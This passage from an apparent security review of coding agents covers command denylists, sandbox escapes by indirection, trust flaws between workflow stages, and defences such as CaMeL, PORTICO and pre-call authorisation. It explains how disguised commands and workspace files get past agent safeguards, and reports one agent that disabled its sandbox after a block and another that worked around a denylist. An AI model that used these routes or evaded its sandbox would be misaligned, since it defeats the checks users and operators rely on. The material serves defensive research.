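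Anthropic replaced the patterns with an allowlist. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) lists Claude Code 1.0.93 as the fixed version and notes that exploiting the flaw reliably requires getting untrusted text into the tool's context.

In May 2026, a team from Compass Security exploited a related kind of mistake in Codex at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays researchers for previously unknown flaws. The team used a single CWE-150 bug and won $40,000, according to Childs (2026) in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*. CWE-150 covers programs that fail to neutralise special characters or control sequences in their input. Childs does not mention a fix or describe the bug further, so it may have had nothing to do with a command filter. Trend Micro, which runs the contest, attributes the successful attacks on Codex and other AI products to unconditional trust in an external tool or protocol. According to Rashidi,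 the rules excluded jailbreaks and modes without permission checks, so the attack had to work in ordinary use.

### Four remedies

One remedy is for the harness to parse commands as the shell does. Adversa AI cites Continue, an open-source coding agent, as the example to follow. Continue splits the command line into words, checks nested commands separately, and asks the user when it finds a variable or when output goes to a program that could run it as code. It also refuses a short list of destructive commands. In Adversa AI's test, none of 21 disguised commands ran without permission. Some nested commands inside quoted arguments and some dangerous options can still get past these checks.

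This protection depends on asking the user. With automatic approval on in Continue's command-line version, 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run. Everyday commands often contain variables, so approval requests are also frequent, and approval fatigue is a risk here too.

The code editor Zed shows how hard it is to match the shell exactly. *Fix shell quote bypass in terminal permission system*, a change to its code, makes Zed use a shell parser to remove quotation marks before comparing words. The parser follows the Unix standard, and according to the change's description, any disagreement with a different shell will cause only unnecessary refusals. That may be true for a denylist, but an allowlist could wrongly permit a command that the parser misread. *CVE-2026-44466* (2026) and *CVE-2026-44462* (2026), both in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describe two more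 kinds of expansion that got past Zed's allowlist. Zed fixed both in version 0.229.0.

Another change, *Reject shell substitutions in terminal tool commands*, is more cautious. If the user has set permission patterns, Zed refuses commands that contain plain variables, because a pattern can't match a value the shell hasn't filled in yet. This is safer than trying to predict the value, but it blocks some harmless commands.

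Alternatively, the harness can run a program without a shell by giving the operating system the program's name and a list of arguments, so that quotation marks and variables have no special meaning. *Source code for scitex_sh._security*, from the small Python library scitex-sh, enforces this by rejecting any command written as a single string. The agent loses the shell's simple ways to connect programs and send their output to files. The program can still handle its arguments unsafely, and the original problem returns if the program is itself a shell.

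Broad allowlists have caused flaws of their own. Before version 1.0.4, Claude Code could read a file and send its contents over the network without confirmation, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) attributes to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". In September 2026, HiddenLayer reported that Mistral Vibe, another coding agent, approved 31 additional commands without checking which files they accessed (CVE-2026-87988). HiddenLayer's summary of the flaw lists no fixed version. Even a narrow allowlist, which permits a program only with particular arguments, can permit more than it seems to. If an agent may both edit and run a project's tests, it can run any command by putting it in a test.

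The operating system can restrict what a command does, however it is written. Zed's *Sandboxing* recommends this because command rules are "of limited use" when an agent runs a complicated script. The table compares the four remedies.

| Remedy | Disguised spellings | Dangerous arguments | Unlisted programs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing as the shell does | Catches many | Needs rules for each program | Needs an allowlist | More approval requests |
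| Running without a shell | Removes the problem | Needs rules for each program | Needs an allowlist | No simple way to connect programs |
| Narrow allowlist | Needs correct parsing | Blocks them if it covers arguments | Blocks them | More approval requests |
| Operating-system limits | Makes them irrelevant | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Some legitimate work needs wider access |

### Denylists as protection against accidents

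A denylist is better suited to stopping an agent's mistakes than an attacker, who will choose a command that the list misses. An agent that makes a mistake has no reason to work around the list, and Backslash Security concedes that a denylist may stop an agent from naively running certain commands. Mistakes are common enough to matter, since Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%.

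Let pᵢ be the probability that an agent uses command i when it performs some unwanted operation by mistake. A denylist D stops a share of these mistakes equal to

Σ pᵢ, summed over every command i in D.

A list of forbidden commands can be fragile by Chen and Lin's definition and still prevent most accidents. Suppose an agent uses one of six commands 95% of the time it prints a file, although 217 others could also print it. Forbidding those six would stop 95% of accidental prints, but an attacker who knew the list would use one of the 217.

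Lists of forbidden commands work best when they are short and cover actions that are disastrous and almost never intended. Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes one that blocks commands to delete a whole disk, the user's home directory, or the current or parent directory. The block applies whatever order the command's options are in, and no setting can switch it off.

Chen and Lin's finding about popularity partly supports this argument. If lists mostly miss obscure commands, they cover the ones an agent is most likely to use by mistake. But deletion, which more lists cover than any other operation, may be an exception. Chen and Lin report almost no link with popularity for deletion, though they also claim a link for all seven operations.

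An agent can also bypass a denylist by accident. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user describes forbidding a program because the agent kept using it to start a server. The agent then put an environment variable in front of the command, and Cursor ran it. This is an ordinary way to start a server, and the user mentions no attacker. One report doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that even a denylist meant only to prevent accidents has to parse common forms of a command correctly.

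After a refusal, the agent may try another command to finish its task, so the 95% in the example applies only to the first attempt. The harness can reduce this risk by asking the user before the agent continues or by explaining the refusal, which helped in the database tests by Zheng and colleagues.

None of these sources measures how many accidents a denylist prevents. A study could give agents ordinary tasks in disposable environments, with and without the list, and count the files lost or exposed. Counting blocked commands instead could mislead, because a blocked agent may get the same result another way.

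The main argument against keeping denylists is that they create false confidence. Adversa AI argues that users switch off human approval when they trust a filter, but it does not measure how often this happens. Developers can reduce this risk by describing a list's purpose accurately. The documentation for SWE-agent, one of the agents in the survey, describes its list of blocked interactive programs as a way to prevent hangs, not as a security measure.

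## Files written inside a sandbox and run outside it

A sandbox limits what a command can do, however the command is written. But the files an agent creates usually stay on the user's computer after the agent has finished, and other programs read them. In July 2026, the security companies Pillar Security and Novee Security described cases in which one part of a system trusted an agent's output from another part and acted on it with greater authority.

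### What a sandbox checks

A coding agent's sandbox typically lets it change files in the project folder, or workspace, and protects the rest of the computer. When a sandboxed program tries to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, the kernel (the core of the operating system) allows or refuses the action according to the sandbox's rules. Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux are two sandboxing tools that work this way.

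NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing restrictions at the operating-system level. A harness can examine a command before it starts, but it can't control the other programs that the command starts. The kernel applies the same rules to all of them. It also checks each action as part of carrying it out, so an attacker normally has no chance to swap the target between the check and the action.

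The sandbox's rules don't apply to programs outside it, such as the user's code editor. If the editor opens a file that the agent wrote, the kernel checks the editor's permissions, which include all of the user's. The editor can then become a confused deputy, like the Unix program in the file race.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), Pillar's main report, divides the boundary into three layers: what the agent can run, what files it can write in the workspace, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. A typical sandbox controls only the first two.

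### Escape by indirection

In an escape by indirection, a sandboxed agent writes a file that it is allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox later treats the content as an instruction. It happens in four steps:

1. The agent writes a file in the workspace, perhaps because of a prompt injection in a document it has read.
2. The sandbox allows this because the file is in a permitted folder.
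3. A program outside the sandbox reads the file, for example when the user next opens the project.
4. That program acts on the content with the user's permissions.

Suppose an agent writes a settings file that makes the editor display "hello" whenever the project opens. The file has no effect until the user opens the project and the editor, which runs outside the sandbox, reads the setting and displays the greeting. If the file can also name a program for the editor to start, the agent can start programs outside its sandbox.

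Write W for the set of files that the agent can write, and R(t) for the set of files that programs outside the sandbox treat as instructions at time t. An escape is possible whenever the two sets overlap:

W ∩ R(t) ≠ ∅

A defender can shrink W by protecting certain files, or shrink R(t) by also sandboxing the programs that read them. R depends on time because a new editor extension may read files that no program used before. A file can therefore become dangerous a month after the agent wrote it, even if its name and content haven't changed. The sandbox's original check is still correct, but it only determined whether the agent could write the file, not whether the file could be run.

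### Where encoding plays a part

The escape rarely needs encoding. The sandbox's rules depend on the file's location, so the content needs no disguise, and the program outside has to be able to read it. Encoding may help earlier, if it gets the prompt injection past a filter. It also matters if the harness scans files before other programs open them. Detection is hard even for a scanner that decodes everything, because a setting that starts a malicious program may look just like one that starts the project's tests.

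However, file names raise the problem of canonical form again. Before version 2.5, Cursor did not properly protect the settings of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. An agent under an attacker's influence could change those settings, and Git would later run commands from them outside the sandbox. Intruder, a security company, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-26268, with a severity of 9.9 out of 10. Cohen and colleagues later got around Cursor's path-based rules because Git can keep its data in a directory with an unusual name. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0.

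### Pillar's seven findings

Cohen and colleagues reported seven findings in Cursor, Codex, and two Google products, the command-line agent Gemini CLI and the code editor Antigravity.

| Product | What the check covered | What it missed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Writing in the workspace | An editor extension later ran the project's copy of Python | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | Known locations of Git settings | Git settings in another location | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
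| Cursor | Writing in the workspace | Cursor later ran a hook from a settings file | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | Writing in the workspace | The editor later ran a task from a settings file | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | A list of forbidden operations | Other features of macOS could run code outside the sandbox | Google lowered the severity |
| Codex CLI | The name of a Git command | Arguments that changed what the command did | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
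| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | The agent's own access to files | Docker could act for the agent with wider access | Fixed in Cursor; disputed by OpenAI and Google |

They group the causes into four types: denylists that omit operating system features, project settings that work as code, allowlists that approve commands by name, and powerful background services that the agent can contact. Docker, which runs programs in containers, is an example of the last type.

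Cohen and colleagues say that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later run, load, scan or treat as safe. That description is broad, and only the top four rows of the table clearly involve a file that a program outside the sandbox read later. The Codex CLI flaw resembles the allowlist mistakes in other coding agents, and the Docker flaw depended on a request to a running service. The findings support the general warning about trusted programs, but the flaws don't all have the same fix.

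The hook flaw shows how hard it is to list the dangerous files. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, Cursor could run hooks from a settings file for Claude Code, a competing product, without separate user approval. A list of Cursor's own settings files would have missed that file. A hook could run when the agent's turn ended, so the window might last only until the agent finished its reply. Pillar Security's *The hook was already in the workspace* rates the flaw's severity at 8.5.

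In the Python case, the file was the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, rather than a settings file. Many projects contain their own copy of the interpreter. A sandboxed agent could replace that copy, and an editor extension would then run the replacement outside the sandbox. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026) lists a severity of 7.7.

### How serious were they?

The companies disagreed most about Docker. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, Lisichkin (2026) says he sent the same finding to all three. Cursor rated its severity high and fixed it, in version 3.0.0 according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73218*. OpenAI agreed the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to assign a CVE number. Google replied that the Gemini CLI documentation already described the risk. The summary table in Pillar's main report lists the issue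 as fixed, although Lisichkin reports a fix only from Cursor.

OpenAI's reason was that Codex blocks access to services such as Docker unless the user explicitly allows it. That is a fair argument about how many users are at risk, but the default doesn't protect users who have allowed access. The attack on Cursor also required the user to turn on a network setting, so the two companies rated a flaw with similar conditions differently.

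Google said both Antigravity findings were difficult to exploit because an attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusts a project containing a prompt injection. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* cites a Neowin report that Google did not patch them. Pillar responds that developers trust unfamiliar projects all the time. The findings are researchers' demonstrations, and neither Google nor Pillar gives figures for how often such trust leads to an attack.

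Trust in a project can reasonably cover the code that came with it, since building or testing the project will run much of that code anyway. It is harder to justify extending that trust to files the agent writes later, such as a new settings file, because the user accepted the trust dialog before those files existed.

A similar dispute arose over the browsers built into coding tools. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) covers work by another company, Forever Security. In Codex, Claude Desktop and Microsoft's VS Code, a page stored in a project could read files elsewhere on the computer if the developer clicked a link to it. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports, pointing to the prompt that asks whether to trust the project. But Anthropic accepted a report that another company filed the next day. Codex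 and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October 2026.

Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, says the prompt gives no protection because the tools are unusable in a project the user hasn't trusted. He offers no data on what users do, but they have an obvious incentive to trust the project.

### One stage trusting another

The program that trusts an agent's output can also be another part of the same automated workflow. Software projects often run such workflows when someone reports a bug or proposes a change, and an agent may read the report, run commands and post a reply before anyone has looked at it.

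Elad Meged of Novee Security tested workflows in the vendors' own code repositories. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he says that prompt injection only delivered the attacks and that the flaws were in how the harness passed trust from one stage to the next. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that the first disclosure came in late July and the full presentation in August, at the Black Hat security conference.

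| Product | Earlier decision | Later use | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A command looks safe to run | The workflow publishes its output | Several patches |
| Gemini CLI | The operator restricts which commands may run | The harness runs commands without applying the restriction | Fixed in 0.39.1 |
| Codex | An agent may write to a shared workspace | The next stage reads what it wrote as trusted instructions | Hardened workflows and a documented warning |

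In the Claude Code case, each decision could look reasonable by itself, because a command that only reads a file changes nothing and the workflow is meant to post results. But reading a file and then posting the result could publish a secret. Checking the command again just before it runs would not help, because it still only reads. The posting stage needs to check instead whether the output contains anything secret and who will be able to read it.

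Anthropic patched each flaw and paid for the reports, but Meged says he learned from each patch where to look next. By the last round he could recover secrets without connecting to an outside server, writing a file or leaving a log entry. He argues that paying for each flaw separately can make a company think it has solved a problem when the underlying design remains the same, though he doesn't call the fixes careless. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* lists CVE-2026-54316 for the Claude Code findings.

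The Codex case is an escape by indirection in which an agent reads the shared file, AGENTS.md. This file holds standing instructions for coding agents. If an attacker influences the stage that writes it, the next stage receives a prompt injection from a source it trusts. OpenAI now describes AGENTS.md as untrusted input in its documentation.

Google's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes two flaws that were fixed in Gemini CLI. Older versions automatically trusted the workspace when they ran without a user present, so they loaded its settings even if the files came from a stranger's proposed change. Separately, a mode that approves actions automatically ignored detailed limits on shell commands. If an operator permitted only one harmless command, the harness would still permit every shell command.

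The advisory rates the problem 10.0, the highest possible score, but describes the impact as limited to workflows that run without a user. It credits both Meged and Lisichkin. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* identifies the problem as CVE-2026-12537. Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI requires explicit trust before it loads such settings and applies the limits on commands in automatic mode too. Google warns that some existing workflows may fail silently as a result.

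The fix leaves the operator to decide whether to trust a workspace. For workflows that process untrusted material, Google advises hardening the workflow and then setting the variable that marks the workspace as trusted. That setting applies to every later run, whatever files a stranger submits, so the protection depends on how well the operator has hardened the workflow.

### A race in the sandbox itself

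Sometimes the sandbox software itself has a TOCTOU flaw. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers, a common form of sandbox, access to a computer's graphics processors. In September 2024 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a TOCTOU flaw that researchers at Wiz had found in versions up to 1.16.1. An attacker could use a specially built container image to gain access to the file system of the host, the computer running the container. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2.

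That fix was incomplete. NVIDIA tracked the remaining flaw separately as CVE-2025-23359 and addressed it in version 1.17.4 in February 2025. That version skips the risky set-up step by default, but Trend Micro warned that turning the step back on restores the flaw. Removing the step is a more reliable fix than adding another check before it.

The attacker in this race must change something at the right moment to break the sandbox's isolation. In an escape by indirection, the isolation works as designed and timing hardly matters. NVIDIA could fix the race condition by changing one product, but fixing Cursor's hooks doesn't prevent an escape through another program that reads the workspace.

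A sandbox can also enforce the wrong boundary. OSV's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025) describes a flaw in which Codex could let the model choose the folder where the agent was allowed to write. The agent could then write outside the folder where the user started the session. According to GitLab, version 0.39.0 fixed this by setting the boundary from the user's starting folder, after converting the path to canonical form.

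### NVIDIA's recommendations and their costs

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory: limits on network access, no writing outside the workspace, and no writing to configuration files anywhere. This guidance is based on the team's experience and doesn't measure how much each control helps.

The ban on writing to configuration files is the most direct defense against escape by indirection. Hooks and the start-up commands of MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit them can choose what runs there. NVIDIA would not let users approve exceptions, so they would have to edit the files by hand. This is inconvenient because people use agents to set up projects.

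This control also depends on a complete list of configuration files, including those of other products, and it would not have covered the replaced Python interpreter. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* goes further and recommends limiting agents to a workspace from which nothing can run. That would suit an agent that writes reports, but a coding agent has to run its code and so needs a separate place to do it.

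NVIDIA also recommends putting the whole code editor in the sandbox, along with hooks, MCP servers and any other programs it starts. In the notation above, this shrinks R(t), and it works even for files that nobody thought to protect. But editors and their extensions often need access that an agent should not have, such as the keys a developer uses to publish software, and each exception weakens the sandbox. The sandbox also protects only the computer it runs on. If the agent's files go into a shared repository, a colleague may open them in an editor with no sandbox.

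Another recommendation is to use a virtual machine, which adds a barrier because it has its own kernel. Most of these sandboxes share the host's kernel, so a flaw in it could give code in the sandbox control of the whole machine. A virtual machine takes time to start and needs maintenance, but NVIDIA says the extra load is often modest compared with running the language model. A separate kernel does not stop an escape by indirection if the host still opens files from a shared workspace.

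NVIDIA wants a new approval for every action that would cross the sandbox's limits. A user might approve one legitimate change to a shell's start-up file. If the harness stores that approval, an attacker can later use it to add a malicious command to the same file. Tying the approval to a hash of the exact change would also prevent this, but a network connection has no fixed content to hash.

NVIDIA addresses approval fatigue by making approval prompts rare. The agent can work freely in most of the workspace, an allowlist covers known needs elsewhere, and an organisation's denylist blocks the most dangerous actions even if the user approves them. The harness prompts the user only for the remaining actions. Someone has to write and maintain these rules, and if they don't suit the agent's work, the prompts become frequent again.

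These controls help only if the agent can't turn them off. In Forever's test of Cursor, the sandbox blocked a command, and the agent disabled the sandbox and tried again, although the web page contained no instruction to do so. The user had approved the command with one keypress. The attack did not work every time, and Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October 2026. NVIDIA advises that an agent's environment must not be able to change its own configuration, which means keeping the setting that disables the sandbox outside the sandbox.

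## What the cases share, and which defences close the gap

The cases differ in how long the gap between check and use lasts and who can exploit it. In most of them, the system checked one thing correctly and then used something else. The table sorts the main cases by what differed between the two.

| Case | What the check covered | What the system used | What differed | Window | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
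| Browser agents | The page as captured | The page at the moment of the click | State: layout, data or a time limit | Seconds | Research prototype only |
| Cursor's MCP entries | The command behind a name | A later command under the same name | State: the command | Unlimited | New approval after any change (1.3) |
| Cursor's script inspection | The first download | A second download | State: the server's reply | Under five minutes | None mentioned |
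| Encoded prompts | The encoded text | The text as the model decoded it | Decoding | None needed | Decoding before the check, for known encodings |
| Cursor's denylist | The command as written | The command as the shell interpreted it | Decoding | None needed | Cursor planned to retire the list |
| Gemini's delayed tool calls | New content in the current turn | The whole conversation | Context | The rest of the session, or longer with memory | Better classifier, according to Google |
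| Divided requests | Each message | All the messages together | Context | A few turns | Classifiers that read the whole exchange |
| Cursor's hooks | Whether the agent could write a file | The file's content, as commands outside the sandbox | Context | Until the agent's turn ended | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor's trusted commands | The command's text | The same command with altered environment variables | State or context | Until the command next ran | Fixed in 2.3 |
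| Claude Code's start-up dialog | The user's trust in a project | The project's code, before the user answered | Nothing; the use came first | None | Fixed in 1.0.111 |
| Unlisted shell commands | The programs on a denylist | Another program that does the same job | Nothing; the list was incomplete | None | Limits set by the operating system |

### Where the sorting is contested

Cursor's trusted commands could go in either of two groups, depending on what the check should have covered. If it should have covered the whole machine, the checked state changed, because it included the environment variables. If only the command needed checking, the command stayed the same while the environment that determined its effect changed. The last two rows fit no group, although Rashidi counts the Claude Code flaw as a race condition.

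Only a minority of real flaws seem to involve a change of state after approval. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 fixed security advisories from three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent executed, and nothing changed between approval and execution. In the other five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. Santos-Grueiro uses the term TOCTOU only when authority is lost after a valid check.

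Repeating the same check just before the action could have helped with the five approvals that outlived a change. It would have returned the same wrong answer in the other 12 cases, because the check never examined the right thing. The sample is small and includes only flaws that the vendors fixed, so the true proportions may differ.

### Are TOCTOU and MCP threats one problem?

In his July 2026 review, Rashidi argues that researchers working on TOCTOU and on MCP threats are studying the same problem, state validation, under two names. He traces both outdated pages and changed tool descriptions to authorisation that is "checked once and trusted forever". He suggests that checking again immediately before use, the usual remedy for a race condition, might also protect tools.

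This is right about a tool whose description changes after the user approves it. But much of the MCP research concerns tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains malicious instructions that can be there from the start. In that case, a second check finds the same text as the first. One study in Rashidi's review found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. Another tested seven MCP clients and found that most did not validate descriptions at all, so they had no earlier result that could go out of date.

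Rashidi's own scoring also gives the two subjects only a moderate resemblance. He names four root causes and marks each as a main cause, a secondary cause or no cause of the problems that a group of papers addresses. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, TOCTOU gets (0, 1, 0, 0). MCP threats get (1, 0.5, 0, 0), because he traces them mainly to the lack of separation between data and instructions. He compares groups by cosine similarity, which is 0 for profiles with nothing in common and 1 for profiles with the same proportions. For this pair it is

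0.5 / √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.45

The same calculation gives 0.71 for TOCTOU and access control. Rashidi adds a bonus when two groups intervene at the same stage, but it applies to neither pair. Calling the two subjects "one problem" is therefore too strong. They overlap when a tool changes after approval, and could share a defence there.

### How CaMeL tracks provenance

Provenance tracking is the main remedy for the lack of separation between data and instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a design for it, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends it.

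CaMeL divides the agent's work between two language models, an idea that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan for it as a short program in restricted Python, without reading any outside content. The quarantined model reads outside content, but it has no tools and returns only the information the plan requires. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, stores the results and calls the tools.

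Text in an email can therefore change a value in the program but cannot add a step. This protects the control flow (which actions happen and in what order) but not the data flow (which values go into those actions), because a planted line could still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address.

To protect the data flow, the interpreter attaches two tags to every value. One records the value's sources, and the other records who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

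### An email and a reply, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the latest email from Ana and then send "Thanks, see you on Friday" to Ana's address, which the user types in. Suppose also that the policy for sending email requires the address to come from a trusted source and allows the text to go only to people who may read everything it was based on.

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a program with four steps: fetch the email, summarise it, display the summary, send the reply.
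2. The interpreter fetches the email. It tags the text with Ana's email as the source and with Ana and the user as readers.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary. The interpreter gives the summary the same tags as the email, whatever the summary contains.
4. The interpreter displays the summary to the user, who is one of the permitted readers.
5. The interpreter prepares the reply. The tags show that both the address and the text came from the user, so the policy allows the call.

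If the email had contained an instruction to forward the user's files, the quarantined model might have repeated it in the summary. But the program has no step that forwards files, so nothing would have happened. Small changes to the task give different results:

| Task | Source of the address | Source of the text | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send "see you on Friday" to Ana | User | User | Allow |
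| Send the summary to Ana | User | Email | Allow, because Ana may read the email |
| Send the summary to Tom | User | Email | Deny, because Tom may not |
| Send "see you on Friday" to an address given in the email | Email | User | Deny, because the address is untrusted |

The last two tasks may be what the user wants. The tags show where a value came from but not whether it is correct, so the policy also blocks legitimate requests. Nikolaou and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him the time of a meeting. Their checker rejects the plan because the address came from other people's messages.

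Because CaMeL tags everything the quarantined model produces, a label isn't lost when the model rewrites what it reads. Nikolaou and colleagues rank sources from most to least trusted and give a derived value the rank of its least trusted ingredient. If p is the rank, with a higher number for less trust, then for a value z made from x and y,

p(z) = max(p(x), p(y))

A greeting that combines the user's own words with a name from the email therefore counts as untrusted. This is cautious, since one harmless word from outside taints the whole greeting.

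### What CaMeL costs, and its 2026 successor

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, without any attacks. CaMeL completed 49 of them. Completion rates varied by environment, from 6 of 21 tasks in Slack to 28 of 40 in the office accounts.

The security policies caused only part of the loss. In 22 tasks, the plan didn't do what the user had asked, and a stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes. Both CaMeL and the new system blocked the plan in 17 tasks. Only the new system completed another nine, mostly because CaMeL had blocked them. CaMeL's policies therefore stopped between 17 and 26 harmless tasks, or 18% to 27%. The experiment did not include an unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how much CaMeL reduces task completion overall. It also included no attacks, so it doesn't give an attack success rate.

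The new system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. It maps every state the plan can pass through and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which can then repair the plan. CaMeLoT can enforce rules about the order of events, such as a rule that every incident ticket the agent opens must later be resolved or passed on. In one test, it caught seven unsafe plans while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but Nikolaou and colleagues had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL cannot express.

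Checking a plan in advance also creates a gap between check and use. For example, the list of people who can read a shared file is not in the plan and may change before the agent sends the file. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. It leaves checks that depend on such facts to CaMeL, which makes them when the tool is called.

The protection also depends on the programming language. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that even restricted Python has features that prevent strong guarantees about where information flows, such as errors that redirect a program. It still describes CaMeL as a useful addition to a sandbox. A sandbox that permits email can't distinguish a normal message from one that leaks private data, whereas CaMeL can check where the data came from.

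### Permissions that end with the subtask

Provenance tags don't limit how long a permission lasts. PORTICO, which Santos-Grueiro presents in *Lingering Authority* (2026), does this for coding agents. A task contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later and what it may never use. A monitor between the model and its tools enforces the contract. In the paper's main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one file and then has to carry it over into a second file:

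1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test.
2. It requests access to the second file. The contract allows this, so the monitor issues handles, which are temporary references that each permit one kind of action on one file.
3. The agent reads and edits the second file through its handles.
4. The monitor runs the tests. When they pass, it withdraws the handles.
5. If the agent tries to use an old handle, the monitor refuses.

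The monitor accepts only events it can verify, such as a test it ran itself or a person's approval. It does not end or extend a permission just because the model writes that the subtask is complete.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never withdraws permissions. In one test, both completed all ten tasks. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other system allowed them all. In a separate test, PORTICO blocked all six late file writes, while the other system allowed them. These results follow almost directly from the design. They show that withdrawal works, but not how often agents misuse old permissions.

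PORTICO makes agents less likely to finish their tasks. In 185 runs of coding tasks, many of which needed extra access, agents completed 161 with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed allowlist. They stayed within the permitted files in every run with PORTICO, compared with 92% of runs with the allowlist. In 42 tests on real software projects, they completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. The shortfall came from contracts that ended a permission too early or gave no way to renew it, and from agents that did not ask for a new one.

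PORTICO's clean security record needs some caution too, because in the main tests the same contract determines what PORTICO blocks and what counts as a violation, so a mistake in the contract would not appear in the score. PORTICO can also have its own TOCTOU gap if a permission ends after the monitor allows a call but before the call takes effect. To close that gap, the monitor has to check again immediately before the effect. The tested version avoids the problem by handling one request at a time.

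### Authorisation before each tool call

Another approach is to check every tool call against fixed rules. The Open Agent Passport, an open specification by Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, gives each agent a signed document that lists its permitted actions and their limits. When the model requests a tool call, the harness pauses it and a policy engine asks five questions:

1. Is the passport active?
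2. Does it permit this type of action?
3. Is there a policy for the action?
4. Has the agent's identity been verified to the level that the policy requires?
5. Does the call break any of the policy's rules, such as a spending limit?

The engine denies the call if any answer is wrong or if the policy service is unavailable. No language model takes part, so the same call always gets the same decision. The median delay was 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests.

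The specification's best-known figure, a fall in attack success from 74.6% to 0%, comes from the original contest with the simulated bank's agent. Attackers succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts at the easiest level and in none of 879 at the hardest. Both levels used the passport, but at the easiest it allowed payments to anyone, with high limits, and at the hardest it allowed no payments, even by honest customers. The figure therefore compares a very loose policy with a total ban and doesn't measure what the check adds. The attackers also chose which levels to attempt.

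The later replay of these attacks on 14 models is a fairer test, because its main comparison leaves out both of these extreme levels. In 68,970 matched pairs of runs, Uchibeke found 105 forbidden payments without the check and none with it. A result of zero still leaves some uncertainty. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. All the runs with the check drew on 790 contest sessions, which gives an upper limit of

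3 / 790 ≈ 0.38% per session

Uchibeke, who founded the company behind the passport, did not test it on legitimate tasks, so the study does not measure how often the passport would refuse a legitimate payment.

The policy engine checks each call separately, so several small payments can add up to more than a user would allow. A draft of the next version includes running totals, much like the session scores that other products use. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a similar system, notes that the passport identifies the agent but not the person behind each message. It adds that both systems fail if an attacker controls the software that is supposed to call the policy engine.

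### Transactions that can be rolled back

All these defences are meant to identify a bad action before it happens. Transactional execution lets the agent act first and can undo the result. The harness saves the state of the files, lets the agent work on a separate copy and examines what changed. It then commits the changes, which makes them permanent, or discards them. The harness can therefore apply rules to what a command did, so an unusual spelling or an unlisted program makes no difference.

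Rashidi describes two systems of this kind. DeltaBox saves only what changed between one state and the next, so saving or restoring a state takes only a few milliseconds. The other system makes each action take effect either completely or not at all. Its developers report that in their own evaluation, which Rashidi did not repeat, it intercepted every high-risk command and rolled back every change it tried to.

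Rollback works only for changes the system controls. It can restore a deleted file, but it can't bring back a sent email or make a leaked secret private again. If an agent reads a stranger's web page and then sends private data, the damage is done by the time anyone reviews the files. The harness has to hold back actions such as emails and payments until the review is over.

The review can also go out of date. Suppose a user approves a software release while the agent is still preparing it, then withdraws the approval. A check for changed files still passes because the files are the same. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the service that makes a change permanent checks the authority for it in the same indivisible step. The approval must still be valid and cover exactly this action, and the facts it depended on must still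 be true.

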